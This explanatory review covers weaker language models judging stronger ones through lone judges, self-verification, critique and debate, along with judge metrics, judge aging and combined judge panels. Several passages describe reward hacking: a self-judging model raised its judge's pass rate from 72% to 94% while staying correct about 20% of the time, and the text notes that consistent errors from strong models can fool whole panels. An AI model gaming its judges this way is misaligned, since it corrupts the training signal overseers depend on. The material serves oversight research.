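# Weaker language models as judges of stronger ones: debate, self-verification and critique

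## What a weaker judge does and how its verdicts are scored

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can grade answers as well as write them. A model that grades is called a judge, and the answer it grades is called the candidate answer. The judge often has no correct answer to compare with, in which case the judging is called reference-free. The judge is also often weaker than the model it grades, meaning that it is less able at the task because it is smaller, reasons less or lacks information. For example, a developer might use last year's model to check this year's.

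*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to grade a larger one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The larger model worked on each problem in private, then wrote out a solution ending in a final answer. Flash Lite saw the problem and the written solution, but not the private working or an answer key, and decided whether the final answer was right. When given one try at each problem, Flash Lite solved about two thirds of them, so for the remaining third it was grading solutions to problems it had failed to solve.

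The most familiar use of such verdicts is scoring models. A developer runs a model on a set of prompts and reports the share of responses the judge passes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that these shares feed into decisions about release. Verdicts can also filter answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each problem from a model, kept only those the judge accepted, and measured how often a kept answer was correct.

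Training is the use with the highest stakes. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If an answer key or a test supplies the reward instead, it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the DeepMind experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

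### Four arrangements

A lone judge reads the question and the candidate answer and gives a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The prompt can be short. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) showed the judge a problem and a solution and asked, "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly gave 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted it, even though the judge was about five times the size of the model that made the mistake.

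In a self-check, a model judges its own answer. Self-verification produces a verdict on whether the answer is correct, while self-critique describes its faults, usually so that the model can revise its work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, built a training loop on self-verification in which one model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its answers without a key, and learned from its verdicts. Such a judge is no stronger than the author of the answer, so self-checking helps only if checking is easier than solving. This is true of some problems, such as factorisation, where multiplying two primes to confirm an answer takes a moment but finding them may take years. A model's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them.

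A separate critic is another model that points out faults in the candidate answer to help the judge or the answer's author. The judge still gives the verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic first agreed or disagreed with a proposed solution and then argued for that position. On a programming problem, a good critic can name an input on which the code fails. The judge can then check that input, which is much less work than checking the whole program.

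Debate makes criticism a contest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original version, in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". DeepMind's 2026 version can be as short as one solution and one attack on it. If the solver's reward is r, the attacker's is 1 − r. In exchanges this brief, a debater differs little from a critic. Elasky and colleagues call their arrangement a debate, although their critic is free to agree and both sides can win.

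Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant its answer. But the assigned answer was wrong half the time, which they concede probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Open consultancy is a fairer test because the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

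### Three ways to make a judge weaker

The obvious way to get a weaker judge is to choose a smaller or older model. Elasky and colleagues paired a Qwen3.5 model that solved 74% of a set of competitive programming problems with a smaller Qwen3.5 judge that solved 65%. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, they paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 63%, with Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 13%. Both judges count as weaker, but the gap is nine percentage points in the first pair and 50 in the second, so results from the two may differ. Parameter count is at best a rough guide to how much weaker a judge is. One judge that Wang tested had 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy but solved nearly as many problems, 58.5% against 61%.

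Another way to weaken a judge is to withhold text. In the reading tasks of the 2024 DeepMind comparison, the debaters had an article and the judge did not. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, and whatever passages the debaters chose to quote, which a software tool checked against the article. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) similarly limited human participants to five minutes for questions on a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Withholding text creates a clean, adjustable gap between judge and debaters, but the gap is in evidence, and the judge may be as good a reader as the debaters. A method that helps such a judge by showing it the right passage may do nothing for a judge that has all the facts but cannot follow the argument.

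Experimenters can also restrict the judge's reasoning. For some runs, the 2026 DeepMind team switched off Flash Lite's chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers, and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge kept its knowledge but had little room to work through a problem itself. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than changing the model does, since two models differ in many ways. It is also the most artificial of the handicaps, because few people would deploy a judge with its reasoning switched off.

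### Why the test problems have known answers

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, code, logic or multiple-choice questions, where someone already knows the answer. These tasks seem a poor place to test judges because, as Kenton and colleagues point out in the 2026 study, anyone who had the correct answers would train on them directly instead of using a judge. Judges matter most for work such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on values.

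Without an answer key, nobody can count a judge's mistakes. A judge that accepts 90% of answers may be grading an excellent model or being misled by a persuasive one. So experimenters keep a key but hide it from the judge and don't use it in training. They use it only afterwards, to measure how often the verdicts were right.

It is an open question whether the findings carry over to tasks without an answer key. Zhou and colleagues expect theirs to hold in any domain where correctness can be reliably defined and checked, but that excludes many of the most important cases. The DeepMind team warns that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. Results on mathematics may therefore overstate how well judges would do on such questions.

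These tests usually score only the final answer, which may be unfair to weaker judges. A solution with faulty reasoning and the right number counts as correct, so a judge that spots an error must still work out the true answer to learn whether the error made the final answer wrong. In a task that assesses the reasoning itself, finding the error could be enough.

### Where the field came from

This work draws on two lines of research, one of which began with human judges. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. They argued from complexity theory that a judge of limited computational power can settle far harder questions by watching a debate than by checking an answer alone. Three years later, Ajeya Cotra suggested practising this kind of supervision on existing models, with supervisors less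 expert than the model.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned Cotra's suggestion into an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. The first experiment replaced the experts with the known answers to multiple-choice questions. Participants who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Only five people took part in each of the two tasks, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outscored the model unaided and so was not the weaker party.

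The other line of research began with the cost of evaluating chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. The judges compared two answers, graded a single answer, or graded with a reference solution. GPT-4, then the leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

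Preference is not the same as correctness. In a small test on ten maths questions, each judged twice, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 was also often stronger than the models it judged. Later work, including DeepMind's 2024 comparison, joined the two lines of research by using weaker language models in place of the human judges.

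### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 candidate answers, of which 70 are correct. It accepts 66 of the 70 correct answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. That makes 66 true positives (TP), 4 false negatives (FN), 18 false positives (FP) and 12 true negatives (TN). Every common measure is calculated from these four counts.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is (66 + 12) / 100, or 78%. That is only 8 points more than a judge would score by accepting every answer unread. Two separate rates are more informative. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 66/70, or 94%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 12/30, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 18/30, or 60%. Accuracy obscures this high false positive rate because most of the answers are correct.

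Researchers who want a single number have several to choose from:

- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates: (0.943 + 0.400) / 2 = 0.67.
- Macro-F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one for each kind of answer. For correct answers F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.86. For wrong answers it is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 0.52. The mean is 0.69.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and truth, from −1 to 1, with 0 for a judge no better than chance. It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), which here is 720 / 1680 = 0.43.

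The table compares this judge with one that accepts everything. The last column shows the first judge with the same two rates, but on a different set of 100 answers, of which 30 are correct.

| Measure | Judge, 70 correct | Accepts everything, 70 correct | Same judge, 30 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 70% | 56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
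| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0 (by convention) | 0.34 |

Only balanced accuracy stays put when the mix of answers changes, and Collot and colleagues recommend it for that reason. They also show what it means for scoring models. If a model's true pass rate is x, the judge reports

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The judge in the example would report 84% for a model that is right 70% of the time and 81% for one that is right 60% of the time. A ten-point difference shrinks to 3.4 points, because the judge multiplies every difference by TPR − FPR, which is 0.343. Balanced accuracy is that same factor on another scale: add one and halve it.

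Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) disagree in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Balanced accuracy is high when the judge accepts most correct answers and rejects most wrong ones. The Matthews coefficient is high only if, in addition, most accepted answers are correct and most rejected answers are wrong. In the last column of the table, balanced accuracy is 67% although only 40% of the accepted answers are correct, which matters when the judge is used to filter answers.

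The dispute is largely about what the metric is for. Balanced accuracy suits comparing judges across different sets of answers, while the Matthews coefficient describes how trustworthy the verdicts are on one particular set. Chicco and colleagues themselves grant that no single number can replace the full counts. In their experiments, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 so that a judge gains nothing by defaulting to one verdict. DeepMind's 2026 study tracks the Matthews coefficient during training and treats a fall in it as the sign that the policy is exploiting the judge.

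None of these numbers weights the two kinds of error by the harm they do, and in training a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. A false rejection withholds reward from a good answer, and where training compares several answers to one problem, it makes that answer less likely next time. But training does not favor answers that the judge rejects, because they earn no reward. A false acceptance, as Elasky and colleagues put it, teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a correct one and may be easier to produce, so training tends to make such answers more common.

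Raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better is called reward hacking. In the example, the policy could learn to solve the 30 problems it gets wrong. Or it could learn to make all 30 wrong answers look like the 18 that already pass, which would raise the judge's acceptance rate from 84% to 96% without changing how good the policy is at mathematics. The self-judging model that Zhou trained did the second. The share of its answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

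## Judging an answer by reading it alone

Most lone judges today are generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas older designs return only a score. Writing out the reasoning generally improves the verdict because the model can work through the problem as it writes. In their main prompt, Zhou and colleagues told the judge to look for mistakes, ignore the answer's length and style, explain its thinking, and finish by labeling the answer correct or incorrect.

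A weaker judge can do this job only if checking an answer takes less ability than producing it, and that depends on the task.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one in factoring and Sudoku. Filling in a large Sudoku grid can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by reading each row, column and box. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared nine tasks using 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Judges improved results most on Sudoku, on a logic puzzle called 3SAT that is also quick to check, and on two sets of maths problems. They helped less on questions of science, general knowledge and common sense. For example, a judge can confirm that a treaty dates from 1648 only if it could have supplied the date itself. Matrix multiplication is similar, because the natural way to check a product is to compute it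 again.

Contest mathematics is a mixed case. The answer to an American Invitational Mathematics Examination problem is a whole number, such as 204, and a judge can't tell from the number alone whether it is right. The judge has to follow the argument for the answer or work out its own.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Their judging is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time.

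### What makes a verdict reliable

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed study of lone judges. They had 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each write answers and judge the answers of all 15. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics (from school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 on logic, reading and graduate-level science. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. From each batch of 64 answers, they picked eight for judging, four right and four wrong where possible.

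Judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems. Two judges that reasoned at length also rejected wrong answers more often on easier problems, but the other judges showed no consistent trend in rejecting them.

False rejections rise on hard problems partly because judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up matching with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the colour Alice moved. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that two of the six balls would work, but calculated the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

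On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. That makes such mistakes a major cause of false rejections, although another language model did the counting.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer matters more for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder questions do not explain the drop. The share of correct answers that judges accepted was mostly above 70%, and it approached 100% when the strongest models wrote them. Judges therefore accept most of what a strong model writes, whether it is right or wrong.

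Weak models make errors that a judge can see without understanding the problem. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A judge who knows no probability theory can still see that this answer contradicts itself. Stronger models more often make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it consistently. The researchers used a language model to check almost 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing conclusions, and these faults were rarer in answers from more capable models.

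The pattern held for nearly every judge in all three subjects. In mathematics, it also held with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with different prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

The judge's own ability at the task also matters, but how much depends on how hard the problems are. On problems that models solve 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the share of them the judge could solve, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics and barely changed in the other subjects. In the easier half of that range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the maths problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judged with balanced accuracy of about 0.7.

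Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy when judging answers to them differed by about 0.1. Spotting a subtle error in someone else's reasoning seems to be a partly separate skill from solving the problem.

On hard logic questions, judges did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match it. The judge rejects every correct answer, but it rejects only half of the wrong answers because the other half match its own. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With ten options, two wrong answers rarely match, and balanced accuracy rises to about 0.44. When a judge does worse than chance, a developer would do better to ignore its verdicts.

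### When a stronger judge adds nothing

If a developer keeps only the answers a judge accepts, what matters is how much better those are than the full set. Lu and colleagues call this the verifier gain. If a share x of the answers is correct, then

gain = TPR × x / (TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)) − x,

where the fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. They checked the formula on 144 pairs of models by drawing answers until the judge accepted one, up to ten times, and it predicted the improvement well.

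The formula implies that filtering improves accuracy less as the true negative rate falls. The following examples use the two rates above, 68% for a weak model and 17% for a strong one, and assume plausible values for the rest. If the weak model is right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers, filtering raises its accuracy to 74%. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers, filtering raises its accuracy to only 82%. The strong model had less room to improve, but the judge also rejected only 17% of its wrong answers.

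Zhou and colleagues tested whether a stronger judge would do better by comparing GPT-4o with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and whenever a strong model had written the answers. Neither judge helped much in these cases, with gains of about ten percentage points at best, so a developer could save money by using the smaller one. On the logic questions, each judge rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

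Filtering helped weak and middling models most. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. This is useful for getting good answers cheaply, but GPT-4o is stronger than the models it was judging, and weaker judges are meant for the reverse case.

### How judges age

A fixed judge should therefore get worse as the models it judges improve. If a developer keeps the same judge for several generations of models, the judge will find each generation's errors harder to detect, and its acceptance rate will rise. That rise will look like progress, but only some of it will come from better answers.

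This matters most for models trained specifically as judges. Training can make a small judge very good. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one with 7 billion parameters that beat GPT-4o by 6.7% at judging reasoning. But the training examples come from the models that exist when the judge is trained.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well fine-tuned judges assess answers from models older or newer than those they were trained on. They split nine open models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both, using the same test questions for each group. The judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair by the same model, one correct and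 one incorrect. It saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it picked correctly both times, so random guessing earns 25%.

The table gives results for judges made by training Mistral-24B on pairs of good and bad outputs, a method called direct preference optimisation. None of the judges had seen the test questions.

| Judge | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
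|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on older answers, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| Trained on newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

The judge trained on older answers lost 3.2 points of accuracy when it judged newer ones. Singh and colleagues trained three base models in three ways each, and all nine judges lost accuracy, by between 0.9 and 6.2 points. The losses were smaller on a set of general-knowledge questions, at most 1.8 points.

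Across the three base models, the untrained judges dropped by an average of 3.5 points and the trained judges by 3.6, so stale training data seems to explain little of the drop. Most of it seems to come from the effect Zhou and colleagues found, that stronger models' errors are harder to see.

Retraining on newer models' answers added between 0.3 and 7.6 points on those answers, and the retrained judges stayed within about three points of the old ones on older models' answers. Continuing an old judge's training helped less on the newer answers, gaining 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points for the three base models, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 from training afresh. The continued training was also shorter, which may partly explain the difference. Singh and colleagues still consider it a balanced compromise.

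Retraining, however, requires knowing which answers are correct. For a developer who uses a judge because there is no answer key, the main option is to retrain it on problems that do have a key and hope that the skill transfers. The same study gives some reason to doubt that it would. Judges did worse on new questions than on questions from their training set, even when all the answers were new, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. Some judges' performance fell more when the questions were unfamiliar than when the answers came from stronger models.

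These losses are small compared with the fall from 68% to 17%, probably in part because the format is different. A judge that grows more lenient accepts more wrong answers when it reads them one at a time, but leniency makes no difference when it has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. A developer who can arrange such comparisons may get a judge that stays reliable for longer, though the method fails when both answers are wrong. The two groups of models were also released less than a year apart, so the study cannot show what happens over several generations.

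### Ratings out of ten

Many tasks have no clear right answer, so developers often ask the judge for a rating instead of a verdict. Judges are lenient here too, and their ratings are inconsistent. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had 12 judges rate every answer ten times without a reference. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

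Judges with nothing to compare an answer with also rated most answers highly, and their ratings were close together. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

Ratings that bunch together produce ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. When it gave two answers different ratings, it ordered them correctly 87% of the time. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%. The judge can evidently distinguish better answers from worse ones to some extent, but whole-number ratings lose much of that information.

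Girrbach and colleagues recover some of this information from inside the model. Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Instead of sampling a single number, the researchers compute the average,

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10),

where p(i) is the probability of rating i. Suppose 8 is the likeliest rating for two answers. If the judge gives one of them a 30% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of a 7, it scores 8.2. If the other has a 40% chance of a 7 and no chance of a 9, it scores 7.6, and the tie is gone. The score is also the same every time. Another version asks whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes". A third trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, which helps when the probabilities themselves are unreliable.

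Averaging the ratings and using the probability of "yes" were both at least as good as ordinary ratings at picking the better of two answers, with average gains of up to five percentage points. The probability of "yes" did worse at matching graded human or GPT-4 ratings, because it is usually close to 0 or 1. In its 2026 experiment, DeepMind used a cruder way to get a graded score, having a judge vote eight times and taking the share of votes in favour.

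These methods make a judge's scores more precise but give it no new information about the answer. A judge that misses the flaw in a proof will still score it highly, however the score is calculated. Most of the tests also measured agreement with human or GPT-4 preferences, so they provide little evidence about whether finer scores catch more errors.

### Judges from another family

A judge may miss errors because it would make the same ones. If so, a judge from a different family (a separate line of models with different training) should help. Lu and colleagues found that judges brought the largest gains on answers from other families, smaller gains on answers from their own family, and the smallest on their own answers.

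Judges that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from their own model family and a slightly smaller share from other families. Training models to reason widened this gap. It raised the Qwen3 models' average solving accuracy by 35.4%. As judges, they then accepted more of their own family's errors but became more useful for checking other families' answers.

This comparison confounds model family with model strength. Models in a strong model's family tend to be strong too, and models from other families are weaker on average. Weaker models make more visible errors and leave more room for improvement, so a strong judge would look better outside its family even if family had no effect.

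In a further analysis, the researchers measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, even when the models came from different families. The pattern held when the researchers instead measured similarity by how well the judge could predict the other model's text, after adjusting for some models' text being easier for every judge to predict. Similarity probably does matter in its own right, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

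It may also have contributed to the 17% figure, where a Qwen judge read a Qwen model's answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because judges from other families also missed more errors as the models got stronger. Choosing an unrelated judge is still sensible, since it requires nothing extra.

### Combining many weak judges

If different judges make different mistakes, several together should do better than one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges and reward models in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one. The questions came from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

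Taking the first answer gave an average accuracy of 68.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 72.2%. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, hardly better than taking the first answer. Weaver reached 87.7%, slightly above OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which answered once. Even a perfect judge would have reached only 91.9%, because for some questions none of the 100 answers was correct. The largest improvement came on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 72.1%.

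What separates Weaver from the plain average is that it gives better judges more weight. The difficulty is finding out which judges are better without an answer key. Weaver infers it from how often they agree. In the simplest case, half the answers are correct and a judge with accuracy a is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If two judges make their mistakes independently, then

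2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for judge A, so its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, all without using the correct answers. Bayes' rule then converts these accuracies into voting weights, under which one judge with 90% accuracy outvotes two with 70%.

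Weaver solves a more general version of these equations, in which each judge has separate rates for right and wrong answers. It first turns every score into a yes or no and discards the least useful judges. It needs the correct answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the model is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored a version that groups questions by the share of answers that were correct, which requires an answer key.

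Running 33 models on every answer takes a lot of computing power, so the team trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On questions from the same benchmark, the smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used a tiny fraction of the computing power.

"Weak" in the paper's title means imperfect. Most of the judges were smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model they judged, but the largest had 72 billion parameters. In a second experiment, judges with at most 8 billion parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.2% with majority voting to 70.0%. Both results show that a panel can get better answers from a model of roughly its own strength, but not that a panel of clearly weaker judges could supervise a much stronger one.

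Combining up to 15 judges beat the best single judge by at most 8.5%, and the later additions contributed little because the judges tended to fail on the same hard examples. The equations assume that judges make mistakes independently, so if five judges all fall for the same plausible argument, their agreement counts as evidence that they are accurate and they get more weight. Strong models' errors are consistent and free of obvious slips, which makes them the kind most likely to fool many judges at once, and training a model against the panel would reward it for making more of them.

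## Verifying one's own answer

Because judges tend to miss the errors of models similar to them, a model is the least independent judge of its own answer. But it is also the cheapest, so researchers have looked for ways to give the check something the first attempt lacked.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the simplest procedure. A model answers a question, for example by naming George Washington as the first US president. They then show the model the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model's score for the answer, called P(True), is the probability it assigns to "(A)".

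Such a score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers scored at 70% should be correct. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated. The team tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths and programming. Answers that the largest model scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this difference was greater for larger models.

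Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers from elsewhere, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false. For example, if a model gives two dates nearly equal probability and outputs one, it has little basis for confidently judging that date right or wrong.

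This check changes only the form of the question, asking the model to recognise an answer instead of producing one. In a second version, before asking about one answer, the prompt lists five that the model gave to the same question, so the model can see which alternatives it produced and how often. For the third US president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The list improved the model's judgements considerably on questions with short answers, but less on programs and written maths solutions.

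### Checking each claim without the draft

A long answer makes many claims, and a single verdict on all of them is not much use. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split the check into parts:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

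In the paper's example, a model asked for politicians born in New York City included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in its list. When it answered separate questions about where each was born, it gave Chicago and Boston, and it left both politicians out of the final list.

The third step works better without the draft in the prompt, because the model tends to repeat what the draft says. The "factored" version therefore gives each question its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers. The researchers had Llama 65B write biographies, which an automatic fact-checker scored. The biographies scored 55.9 with no checking, 60.8 with the draft in the prompt, 63.7 with the draft left out, and 71.4 when the model also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step.

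Hiding the draft helps because models often give a wrong fact in a long answer but the right one when asked directly. On list questions built from Wikidata, only about 17% of the items Llama 65B listed were correct, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those items. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes/no questions. In the published examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question stated. P(True) has the same weakness, since it also asks the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

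The check also removed some correct items. On the Wikidata lists, the most accurate version cut wrong items from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and correct items from 0.59 to 0.38.

Hiding the draft makes the check independent of the draft, but the same model still does the checking. If it has learned the wrong birthplace, it will give that birthplace in both the draft and the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection about engineering, where a model's knowledge is often thin or out of date, and combines the check with a search of outside documents.

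### Agreement among repeated answers

A model can also check its answer by solving the same problem many times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the model writes 40 solutions with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program picks the most common final answer. No person or model judges the solutions. On a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, but raised that of the much weaker UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

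Choosing a model's most common answer works when its correct solutions agree and its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but the correct answer will almost always win a vote among 40 attempts. Now suppose the model overlooks the same case in 45% of its attempts and so reaches the same wrong answer. That answer will win more often than not, and taking more samples makes it more likely to win.

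Agreement among a model's repeated attempts at a question gives information about how its answers are distributed, which a single attempt does not reveal. It cannot expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Checking for agreement also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which rules out proofs and essays.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions with a higher probability under the model. This made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. The weighted vote was correct 74.1% of the time, against 74.4% for a plain vote.

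### Models that check as they work

These procedures check an answer after the model has finished it, but newer models trained to reason at length often check their work along the way. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check afterwards brought the reasoning models almost no gain, perhaps because they had already caught the errors they could catch.

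Counting the phrases that signal checking does not show that the checking works. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found most such checking to be "fake verification", which has little effect on the final answer.

### Grading olympiad proofs step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues published *Hard2Verify*, a much harder test, in October 2025. They took 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a judge could not just compare the final answer with one it had memorised. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on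 an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only four of Claude's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

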